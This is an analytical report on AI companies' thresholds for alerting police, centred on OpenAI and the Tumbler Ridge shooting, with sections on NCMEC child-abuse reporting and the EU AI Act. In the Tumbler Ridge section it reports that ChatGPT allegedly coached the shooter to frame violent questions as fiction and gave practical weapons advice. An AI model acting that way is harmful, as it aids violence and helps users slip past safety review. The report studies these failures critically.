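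A test that required a target, a means and a time would have been very strict, because a person can plan an attack without telling a chatbot all three. But the wording of the new rules doesn't fully explain why this account would have been referred under them. OpenAI still looks for an "imminent and credible risk", and the attack came seven or eight months after the ban. Perhaps nothing was imminent in June, and the reviewers may have applied the old test correctly. A test of imminence suits an emergency call better than a danger that develops over months. Whether OpenAI refers the next such account will probably depend more on how its reviewers and experts interpret the policy than on its wording.

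It is also unclear when OpenAI changed its rules. O'Leary said the work with experts had begun "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had told his government that the police would have heard about Van Rootselaar if the changes had been in place before the killings, according to CP24 (2026). This suggests the changes came too late. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI changed its rules in stages. Reporters asked the company for the date and got no answer, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* (2026).

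The date matters because a company that loosens its threshold can also apply the new one to old cases. If OpenAI changed its rules in the autumn of 2025, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence that year and found Van Rootselaar's months before the attack. In March 2026, Solomon asked OpenAI for this kind of review, covering every message it had flagged in the past year, to reconsider whether to refer each one to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

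### What others already knew

Like OpenAI, the police had warnings about Van Rootselaar. They had visited her family's home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health and self-harm, according to Q107's *Father of Tumbler Ridge school shooter issues statement*. CTV News reported that they had also apprehended her under the Mental Health Act, which lets officers take someone to be assessed, so at least one health service had presumably examined her.

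About two years before the attack, police seized guns from the home, but the lawful owner successfully petitioned a court for their return. Keeping those guns would not have removed either of the two weapons police believed the shooter had used. Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald, who commands the RCMP in British Columbia, said police had never seized either one, Global News (2026) reported. She killed her mother and brother with a shotgun that police found among other firearms at the house. Police did not know where the main gun used at the school had come from, CTV News reported in the aftermath.

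The secondary school probably had little recent information about Van Rootselaar, who had dropped out about four years earlier, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooting*. She had made an online game that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall, but it became widely known only after the attack.

The police knew about the crises at home and the guns but not about the chats. OpenAI had the chats, but a software company would not normally see a teenager's medical and police history. To apply OpenAI's threshold, reviewers still had to judge how dangerous she was from the conversations alone.

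A rough calculation shows how much the missing history could matter. Suppose that 20,000 people a year write something about gun violence that a reviewer finds disturbing, and that two of them are planning an attack. Each person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and few police forces would send an officer on that basis. Suppose also that police records show a recent mental health crisis and guns at home for one of the two, and for 1% of the harmless users. Searching the records would narrow the list to about 201 people, one of whom is dangerous. That is still a poor basis for an arrest, but it might justify a careful visit.

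To produce the list, however, the company would have to give the police the names of nearly 20,000 people who were not planning anything, and the second attacker would still not be on it. If the company sends only the cases that look serious from the chats, it protects far more people's privacy but leaves out some users whose history would have changed the assessment.

### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

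Nobody knows whether a call in June 2025 would have saved anyone. Eby has said that the attack could have been prevented, and British Columbia's lawsuit asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It is hard to dispute that a call could have prevented the attack, but much harder to say how likely that was.

For the call to prevent the attack, someone at the RCMP would have had to connect the account with a teenager in Tumbler Ridge and tell the local officers. The officers would have had to visit her, and then find legal grounds to detain her or remove the guns. Whatever they did would have had to remain effective until February. If the chances of these four steps were 80%, 70%, 50% and 50%, the call would have had a 14% chance of preventing the attack. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or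 lower.

Van Rootselaar's history could have made the police either more or less responsive. Officers who already knew the family might have seen reports of violent fantasies as a serious change, because their earlier visits had mostly concerned self-harm. Or they might have filed the referral as one more mental health call about someone doctors had already assessed. The police in Melbourne had far more on record about Toby Loughnane than Canadian police apparently had about Van Rootselaar, and still rated Maryam Hamka's risk as medium.

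OpenAI could not have known in June which of its disturbing users would kill. Even a 14% chance of saving eight lives seems well worth one phone call, but it should be weighed against the downsides of calling about every user who looked equally dangerous. Outsiders can't do that without knowing how many such users there were.

Causation also matters to the lawsuits, because plaintiffs in negligence cases normally have to show that the negligence caused their loss. A court that asked whether a call would probably have prevented the deaths would reject the claim if the chance of that was 14%. Molina Sánchez's proposal for Spain would award victims part of the damages for the lost chance of protection.

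### Who should decide what reaches the police

Eby called OpenAI's new rules "cold comfort" for Tumbler Ridge. He argued that AI companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds, especially if they face no consequences for missing a case. He asked the federal government to set a minimum standard for all of them. Federal ministers also said they were disappointed in OpenAI. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not do so quickly, The Logic reported.

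OpenAI responded that it has to look for signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of hundreds of millions of people, most of whom use ChatGPT responsibly. It offered to keep revising its criteria with the government and to set up a direct contact with Canadian police. The contact would help referrals reach the right office, but it would have made no difference in June, when the company decided not to send one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

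Giansante (2026) makes the best argument for a legal duty in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, an opinion piece published by CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on technology and the public interest. She points out that AI companies have no clear legal framework for what to do when their systems detect dangerous behaviour. Banks must report transactions that look like money laundering, and health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat, but an AI company makes its own rule and faces no penalty for getting it wrong. Giansante concludes that the company's incentives favour doing nothing.

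She is right about the missing duty, although the incentives are more mixed than she suggests. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits for not making a report, and a company in that position may start to report too much. A legal threshold for reporting could therefore protect users as well as potential victims, if it also specified which conversations companies should not report.

Critics of mandatory reporting worry about where the threshold for reporting would be. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She thought a law was possible if Parliament wrote it narrowly. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada,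 questioned how far private companies should have to work for the state.

Fraser gave critics some reason for concern when he spoke of learning about conversations that "law enforcement is currently blind to", as quoted by paNOW. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts partly because they don't want to tell anyone else. Some may be frightened by those thoughts and looking for help. If they expect a police visit, they may stop asking, and the company will lose the chance to direct them to a doctor or helpline.

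Fiction makes the problem worse because a novelist may also ask a chatbot how a gunman would enter a school. If the Mother Jones report is right, ChatGPT taught Van Rootselaar to make her questions look like a novelist's. A system would be easy to evade if it ignored questions framed as fiction, but reporting them would send police to writers' homes. The incident at Kenwood High School shows how badly a police response can go when officers hear only that somebody may be armed.

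### The American duty to warn

One of the plaintiffs, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases part of his case on a duty that Californian courts created for psychotherapists. Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, explains the duty's origin. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

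Her family sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a mental health professional who has good reason to believe that a client seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person, such as warning them or telling the police. Most American states now have some version of this duty.

Stacey argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted somewhat like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under Californian law. That is true and may defeat the argument, but the reason for the duty has little to do with a licence. Lior reasons that someone with special knowledge of a serious threat and the ability to do something about it may have to act. An AI company may have both. It also has weaker duties of confidentiality than a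 therapist, at least in the United States, so it has less excuse for staying silent.

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, nevertheless sees three difficulties. The first is accuracy, because trained professionals find it hard to predict violence and chat reviewers are not clinicians. Reviewers also work from what someone typed, while a therapist has usually met the patient and can ask another question before deciding.

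Scale is the second difficulty. A therapist may have dozens of patients, but an AI company has hundreds of millions of users, so even a tiny rate of false alerts would affect many people. A company could also escape a duty that depends on what it knows by monitoring less, so a badly written duty would punish companies that monitor. If OpenAI had never scanned for violent conversations, it would not have found the account, and the plaintiffs would have no reviewers to cite.

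Finally, Poddar named his victim, but many violent conversations with chatbots mention no target, so the company can warn only the police. Poddar's therapist did alert the police, but they released him, and he later killed Tarasoff. This failure after one institution had alerted another is one reason to doubt that a single call to the RCMP would have been enough.

Lior proposes a narrow duty that would begin only after a system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case, and would at first cover only the most serious and credible threats. Van Rootselaar's account had been flagged and reviewed, but OpenAI's staff reportedly disagreed about whether the threat was serious and credible enough. Lior's proposal would not have settled that disagreement by itself, but it would have let a court or a regulator review the company's judgment.

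The human review in her proposal would reduce false alerts, but it could also give companies a reason to review fewer cases. Lior describes a lawsuit alleging that Google flagged the account of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content without restricting it. He took his own life in October 2025. If the duty began only with a human review, a company could leave 38 automatic flags unread without breaching it. The law would also need to specify which flags a person must read. American companies already have to report child abuse imagery they find, but an illegal picture is usually easier to recognise than an intention to kill.

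### The lawsuits and the inquest

By November 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. Witnesses filed about 30 of the cases in September, after OpenAI withdrew from mediation, according to Eby in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

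OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California, and that some families could recover very little under the province's wrongful death rules. In November the company asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games.

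The free speech argument could protect what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, if a court accepts the comparison with books. It is less obviously relevant to the claim that OpenAI's staff knew about a threat and didn't report it.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret. The company had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the police investigation and an American law on electronic communications. Corley found that it had not shown strong enough reasons. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley set the release for 8 December but held back conversations with practical advice on weapons and explosives.

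The logs should let outsiders compare what OpenAI's reviewers could read in June with the threshold they had to apply. But readers will already know the outcome, as Sanger did when she examined Loughnane's record. To test the decision fairly, someone would have to mix the June conversations with other chats flagged that month and ask reviewers who didn't recognise any of them to choose which to refer.

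The lawsuits can make OpenAI explain its actions, but they are against no other organisation in the chain, so they may not examine why the earlier police visits and the assessment led to nothing more. British Columbia is suing over OpenAI's failure to call the police, but it also oversees the health care that the shooter may have needed. This gives the province a reason to emphasise OpenAI's part, though it doesn't make its claim wrong.

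In March 2026, British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, announced an inquest into all nine deaths but did not set a date. CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that it will examine how the mental health and public safety systems work together and how the killer got her guns. It will also consider the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. Hitchins (2026) reported in *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* that the police said in July their own investigation was still active.

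The inquest could bring the chats, the medical assessments and the gun records together for the first time. It may be weakest in examining OpenAI's role, since most of the people who made the decision work in another country. The company had no Canadian office in February, and Canada's privacy commissioner has said that foreign technology companies without one are harder to investigate.

### What Canada's bill would require

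The federal government introduced House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which it calls the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Researchers had disagreed about whether a law on online harms should cover chatbots at all. Owen and Hayes urged the government to include them, while the law professor Michael Geist opposed the idea in Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. The government included them, and three parts of the bill concern cases like Van Rootselaar's:

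- If a user expresses an intention to hurt others, the chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human support.
- Services would have to be open about their thresholds for reporting crises, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*.
- A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP that someone may be about to kill or seriously harm another person.

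The commission could inspect companies, order them to comply with the law and fine them. In Bovens's terms, it would be a forum that could impose consequences, which Canada lacked in June 2025. But the bill leaves the question of whether to call the police to guidelines. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked a duty to report violent content, which her province had asked for, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

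Guidelines have some advantages over a fixed rule. The commission could revise them as it learned how many referrals were useful, and a company would have less reason to report every angry teenager for fear of a fine. They would also give a court or a coroner an outside standard for judging a company. But a company could depart from them in difficult cases, where they matter most.

The bill only partly addresses companies' incentive to avoid noticing threats. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, services wouldn't have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. But a chatbot can't interrupt a dangerous conversation unless some system recognises it, so companies would need to detect threats as they happen, without necessarily having a person read them afterwards. The bill also excludes private messaging, so the law would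 treat the same threat differently depending on whether someone typed it to a chatbot or to a friend.

Disclosing a threshold would show what a company intends to report. To judge whether the threshold works, the commission would also need to know how many accounts the company flags, how many a person reviews, and how many it refers to police. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but did not specify any figures in her letter. The police would also have to record and share what they found when they followed up each referral. Without that information, the commission could not tell whether a rise in referrals meant that the company was finding more dangerous people or reporting more harmless ones.

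## Compulsory reporting of child abuse imagery in the United States

OpenAI had no settled legal duty to tell police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and its staff disagreed about whether to do so. By contrast, an American company that finds child abuse imagery on a user's account must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit organisation that has run a national reporting service, the CyberTipline, since 1998. This duty doesn't determine what the report must contain or ensure that the police will have time to investigate it.

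### From the platform to the investigator

A report usually starts with software. The simplest kind compares hashes, which are codes calculated from files so that identical copies of an image have the same code. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to a shared list. At the end of 2025, 78 companies had access to the list, which held 12.1 million hashes. Comparing hashes requires no AI, but to find new images, or conversations in which an adult is grooming a child, companies also use AI classifiers, which estimate how likely something is to be abusive.

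The company then sends a report to NCMEC. Pfefferkorn describes in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* how NCMEC staff try to work out where the user is, and sometimes where the child is, before sending the report to the police responsible for that place. In the United States, the report often goes to an Internet Crimes Against Children task force, a regional team of investigators from several police agencies. An investigator decides whether to pursue the report, and usually needs a subpoena or search warrant to get the user's details and messages from the company.

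American companies have users worldwide, so only 9% of the 2025 reports concerned the United States. That still left 1.9 million reports that NCMEC could connect to a particular state.

### What the law requires and leaves open

The reporting duty in section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code applies once a company has actual knowledge of an apparent crime. Coffren (2025) testified to the Senate for NCMEC that the section doesn't require companies to look for abuse, remove the material after they report it, or send timely and substantive information. A company can therefore obey the law by reporting little more than that it found an illegal file.

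Congress had a constitutional reason not to make companies search for child abuse imagery. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If the law forced companies to scan their users' files, courts might treat the companies as government agents and exclude the resulting evidence from trials.

U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or the REPORT Act, extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, which means persuading a child into sexual acts over the internet. It also raised the maximum fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report. For a company with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum went from $150,000 to $850,000 for a first failure and from $300,000 to $1 million for later ones. Companies must now keep the reported material for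 a year instead of 90 days, so the evidence should still exist if an investigator gets to a report after four months.

These rules encourage companies to report doubtful material they find, but also discourage them from looking for it. A company risks a fine if it stays silent about something it has found, while section 2258B protects it from most lawsuits over the reports it makes. A company that never looks will rarely have the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. Lior saw the same danger in a duty to warn about violence.

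Events in Europe suggest that reporting depends heavily on companies' willingness and freedom to look for abuse imagery. In December 2020 a change in European Union law stopped online platforms from scanning for it voluntarily. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58% before a temporary exemption allowed scanning again, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself probably did not fall by nearly as much. The exemption expired in April 2026.

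### What the yearly counts measure

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023, 20.5 million in 2024 and 21.3 million in 2025. Much of the variation comes from changes in reporting. In testimony to Congress for NCMEC, Souras attributed the 2024 drop to a new feature that lets a company bundle reports about one viral image into fewer reports. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and has long sent the most reports, began using the feature in March 2024. The bundled reports still list every user.

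Bundling can't explain the whole drop, because no other company used it. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) released letters asking Google, Microsoft, Discord and X why their reports had dropped sharply since the REPORT Act. Such a drop could mean less abuse, less searching by companies, or fewer useless reports, and the count alone doesn't show which.

Reports of child sex trafficking rose, mostly because the wider duty requires companies to report it. Platforms sent 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic reflection of how much trafficking happens online, and it is probably right.

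The total rose in 2025 because of mistaken reports from Amazon. The company scans public web data for known abuse imagery before it trains AI models on the data, and in 2025 it reported 1,098,047 possible finds. People who later checked them confirmed only 4,376, Amazon (2026) told the Senate, and the company withdrew the other 1,093,671. Without the withdrawn reports, the 2025 total would be about 20.3 million, slightly lower than in 2024.

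The scan may still have wrongly flagged only a tiny share of the items it examined. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If the total was two billion, the scan wrongly flagged about one in 1,800, yet it produced 250 false alerts for every true one because the base rate was low, as in the worked example at the start.

Amazon's reports also misled the public. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for a link to generative AI, which companies could tick for old images found in training data as well as for newly generated ones. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains that this made the reports look like a surge in AI-made child sexual abuse material (CSAM). NCMEC said it was updating its reporting system.

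### Why police struggle to find the urgent reports

In April 2024, Stanford University researchers published a study of the whole reporting chain, based on interviews with 66 people, including police, NCMEC staff and platform employees, according to Newser. They found that, besides the volume of reports, part of the problem was that officers could not tell which to investigate first. Two reports may each describe a user who uploaded one illegal image, with nothing in either to show that one will lead nowhere and the other to a man who is abusing a child at home.

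Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a summary of the study, calls the CyberTipline "enormously valuable" but says officers can't prioritise its reports accurately. The researchers blamed vague reports from platforms, slow improvements to NCMEC's technology, and legal limits on who may open a file. They also proposed that platforms label viral memes. Sharing an illegal clip as a joke or in outrage may trigger the same kind of report as collecting such material, but police would rarely treat the two as equally urgent.

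In 2025 NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. More than 10% of companies' reports didn't include enough information to show where the offence had happened, and Amazon submitted about half of those. NCMEC described other companies' failings to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. The table draws on the committee's summary, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

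| Company | Reports in 2025 | What NCMEC found |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | over 3.6 million | Many concerned content unrelated to child exploitation |
| Snapchat | over 752,000 | Where police gave feedback, they could not act on over 80% |
| X.AI | over 135,000 | Police could not act on more than 90% until the company sent them again with more detail |
| Grindr | over 111,000 | 4% gave any location, down from 35% in 2024 |
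| Lightspeed Systems | 1,549 | None gave a usable location |

Even a company that sells monitoring software to schools, as Lightspeed does, can send a report without the location police need. The share of Grindr's reports that included a location fell while the legal duty to report was growing stricter. This was possible because the law requires companies to report but doesn't specify what a report must contain.

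### Meta's reports and its reply

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025. NCMEC complained of "consistency and quality issues" in almost 1.2 million reports about enticement and trafficking, and said that police could not pursue many of them. One cause was an AI classifier that estimates users' ages. If a user claimed to be an adult but the classifier estimated that they were a child, Meta could report a sexual conversation in which nobody had said they were under 18.

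Meta (2026) told Grassley that investigators had complained that its reports didn't explain why it thought the person was a minor, so they couldn't persuade a court to let them request the records. The investigators also said they had too few staff to check on every possible child. Meta changed its wording in March 2025, and its text-based reports now include at least 30 messages in case the child mentions their age. Since December 2025, it has marked reports in which the classifier is the only sign that the user is a minor.

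Meta also blamed part of the volume on NCMEC. In September 2025 the two organisations introduced a category for less serious sexual messages, which NCMEC was supposed to keep out of the task forces' main workload. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending these reports straight to the task forces. Fixing the error reportedly meant that the task forces received about 45% fewer reports without abuse imagery. If that is right, investigators spent about four months receiving reports that both organisations had agreed to hold back, and any investigator who saw only Meta's name on them would naturally have blamed Meta.

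NCMEC and Meta also disagree about the threshold for escalating reports. NCMEC said that on 11 occasions Meta failed to escalate a report in which a child expressed suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to escalate only the most urgent of such cases. Both statements may be true, but neither organisation published the 11 cases, so outsiders can't judge whether Meta misapplied the threshold or the threshold was too strict.

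### What a senator's questions changed

Grassley sent NCMEC's complaints to eight companies in April 2026 and published their replies in June. *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) reports that, according to NCMEC, all eight had "significantly improved" their reporting by August. Grindr had resent about 7,000 old reports with better location data and promised to do the same for another 54,000. Amazon's staff now check material found by scans of the public web before the company reports it.

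Grassley couldn't fine anyone for a vague report, because the law doesn't forbid vague reports. In Bovens's terms, he was a forum, but the main consequence he could impose was bad publicity. The publicity seems to have achieved within four months what NCMEC's private requests had not. TikTok had earlier told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and couldn't say when it would fix its reports.

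The evidence for the improvement is NCMEC's own assessment, and the committee doesn't report in its summary how many more investigations followed. NCMEC also depends on some of the companies it assesses. Amazon has a seat on its board and gives it millions of dollars in computing credits, while Meta helped develop the software NCMEC uses to send reports to police. NCMEC still criticised both companies, but a body without such ties would be a more convincing judge of whether they have improved.

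### United States v. Wilson

Amazon's new check is useful for a legal reason as well as for accuracy. Google's software detected four images attached to Luke Wilson's emails. Their hashes matched those of images that Google employees had viewed and classified as child abuse, but nobody at Google opened Wilson's files. NCMEC didn't open them either before forwarding them to the San Diego task force. An officer there viewed the images without a warrant and used what he had seen to apply for warrants to search Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that the officer had violated the Fourth Amendment.

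Police can normally repeat a search that a private party has made, because the owner has already lost that much privacy, but they need a warrant to go further. The government argued that the hash match had in effect already revealed what the images were. The court disagreed, because the officer was the first person to look at Wilson's files and learned something new by doing so, as The Federal Docket's *United States v. Wilson* explains. It threw out his conviction for possessing and distributing the images.

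Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open files after a hash match. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already allowed it, and Inside Privacy (2021) described growing tension between the courts. The case for allowing it is strong when the match is exact and a person has carefully checked the original image, since the officer will almost certainly see the same picture. It is much weaker for a looser match or an AI classifier's estimate. Amazon was supposedly looking for known images too, but more than 99% of its finds were false.

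In the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, a company that skips human review passes extra work to the police. To use invented figures, if a reviewer needs half a minute to look at a file and an officer needs two hours to get a warrant, then for 1,000 files the company saves about eight hours and the police spend 2,000. The real difference is probably also large. The child in the picture may have to wait while the officer gets the warrant. NCMEC can't simply do the review for the company, because in 2016 another appeals court treated it as part of the government for this purpose.

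Companies have reasons other than cost to avoid opening files. Looking at abuse imagery all day can harm the people who do it, and many victims don't want another stranger to see the pictures. A company could limit the viewing by having people look only at new images and one copy of each known image, but *Wilson* requires someone to look at the particular user's file, even when a second look adds almost nothing to what the company knows.

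### The father whose account Google closed

Human review doesn't help if the reviewer and the AI are missing the same facts. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom the press calls Mark, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a medical provider needed to see them. His wife sent the pictures to the provider, a doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the boy recovered. But Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to Google, whose AI flagged them. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content", Gizmodo reported. Google also sent a report to NCMEC, which passed it to the police.

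Google's employees had reviewed the case and also flagged a video on the account. They could see a naked child but not the doctor's request. The San Francisco police served warrants on Google for everything in the account and concluded that "no crime occurred", according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. Mark learned of the investigation only when the police wrote to him, ten months after he took the photographs.

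The father sent Google the police's conclusion clearing him, but the company still refused to restore his account, according to the digital rights group EFF. He lost his phone plan and more than a decade of emails and photographs, including those of his son's first years. The same thing happened to another father, in Houston, whom police also cleared. PhoneArena's *Man cleared by cops after taking medical photo of his kid* reported that a Google spokesperson said the company followed American law in defining abuse imagery.

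In most of the earlier cases, the first organisation never learned how its alert turned out. Google did learn, because the father told it, but nothing obliged it to change its decision. The duty to report ends when the report reaches NCMEC, and Google closed the account under its own terms of service. The police had investigated the father and found that he had committed no crime, so it is hard to justify keeping his account closed on the grounds that he might still be dangerous. That reason might be reasonable if the police had dropped the case for lack of evidence.

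Google made more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled over 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If Google was wrong about one account in a thousand, about 270 people were in Mark's position that year. Nobody outside Google can check the real rate, partly because few parents would tell a newspaper that police had investigated them for child abuse.

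### Whether the results justify the volume

The Stanford researchers criticised the system but accepted that it helps to find children and convict offenders. More than 800 of the enticement reports in 2025 concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. Without a reporting duty, some companies would probably send nothing, and police would have no way to learn of many of these cases. However, NCMEC's main report for 2025 counts reports, files and referrals but gives no totals for arrests, convictions or rescued children, so readers can't use it to work out how many reports it takes to protect one child.

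The harm a bad report does depends on how long it takes to recognise. Amazon's million false reports contained no user or location, so investigators could set them aside together. A report that identifies a user and a town but doesn't explain why a child is thought to be involved takes much longer, because an officer has to make enquiries before dismissing it. Officers who receive hundreds of these a month may also develop the alert fatigue found among doctors. Convincing false reports do the most harm to the people accused, as Mark's case shows.

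Suppose a task force receives 20,000 reports a year, has time to investigate 1,000, and can't tell which 200 involve a child who is being abused at home. It will reach about 10 of those children. If better reports let officers set aside half of the 20,000 without losing any of the 200, they will reach about 20 with the same staff. Reaching most of the other 180 would take more investigators or much better information. Receiving fewer reports would help only if companies stopped sending the ones that don't involve these children. If companies searched less, the task force would have a shorter queue but might never hear of some of the 200.

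## How the law divides duties along the chain

The American duty to report child abuse imagery falls on the company that finds it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers more of the chain by giving separate duties to the organisation that supplies an AI system and the one that uses it. Because these duties depend on an organisation's relationship to the system rather than to the alert, a police officer who hears about an alert by telephone may have no duties under the Act.

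The Act also covers only AI, so it doesn't apply to an ankle tag that follows a rule written entirely by people, or to a flag that an officer typed into a database.

### Providers and deployers

Under the Act, a provider is a person or body that builds or commissions an AI system and then supplies it to others or puts it into use "under its own name or trademark". A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal purposes. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces both definitions.

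Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for listed uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and identifying people remotely by their faces.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject that output and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not help much. In the cockpit experiments, students who had learned about automation bias missed just as many unannounced events as the others. Green doubts that people can provide the oversight such rules demand.

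For remote face recognition, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this check disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities, so the officials most able to arrest someone may be exempt.

The check also covers only the deployer's own actions. In Angela Lipps's case, West Fargo police ran the search and Fargo police sought the warrant. Under the Act, West Fargo would have been the deployer, and it is doubtful whether Fargo would have needed a second person's confirmation. Article 26 partly closes this gap by barring police from making decisions that harm someone's legal position based solely on a match from such a search. But Fargo's detective had also compared other photos, so he could have argued that the decision rested on more than the match.

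Under Article 26, the deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, warn the provider and the authorities about risks, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This last duty addresses what Nguyen and colleagues call nominal responsibility, but only inside one organisation, because a hospital can authorise a nurse to overrule its software but not to send a police patrol.

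Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies that system, or adapts another AI system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then usually give the new one information and technical access. The article also requires companies that supply parts or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and access the provider needs, with an exception for some open-source tools.

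These rules cover handing over software. No article requires a similar written agreement for handing over alerts, although a warning could be lost between a hospital and a police force as easily as a technical document between two software companies.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of these duties are not yet in force. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament has since updated.

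| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Help staff understand AI (Article 4) | In force since February 2025, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Human oversight, supply agreements, deployers' monitoring and logs (Articles 14, 25 and 26) | Delayed to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Formally in force since 2 August 2026, but dependent on delayed rules |

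The duty to help staff understand AI also covers people who operate it on an organisation's behalf, such as a contractor's employees. The organisation must take steps to develop their knowledge but doesn't have to guarantee that they reach any particular level.

The Omnibus did not change the date when Article 73's reporting duty starts to apply. But the duty covers only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to report on. A regulator could reply that lawmakers would have postponed the reporting duty too if they had wanted that result.

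If a provider places even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy a detector in 2031 that is still exempt because the vendor first sold it in 2027. Vendors update AI products often, which should bring many of them under the Act sooner, but the exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid major safety improvements.

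National authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026. In practice, a country can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026).

### A hospital, a contractor and a telephone call

To see how the full rules would work, suppose a vendor sells triage software to a hospital's emergency department. The software ranks arriving patients by urgency and raises an alert when a patient's notes suggest that the patient may be attacked again. At night, a contractor's nurses screen these alerts and call the police about the serious ones.

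One night the software correctly flags a woman with injuries to her neck. A nurse calls the police and explains the danger. The operator records the call as information, not as a request for a visit, and nobody goes to see her. Two days later her partner attacks her again and seriously injures her.

The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. If the software isn't also a medical device, which would bring in other rules, the duties would fall roughly as follows.

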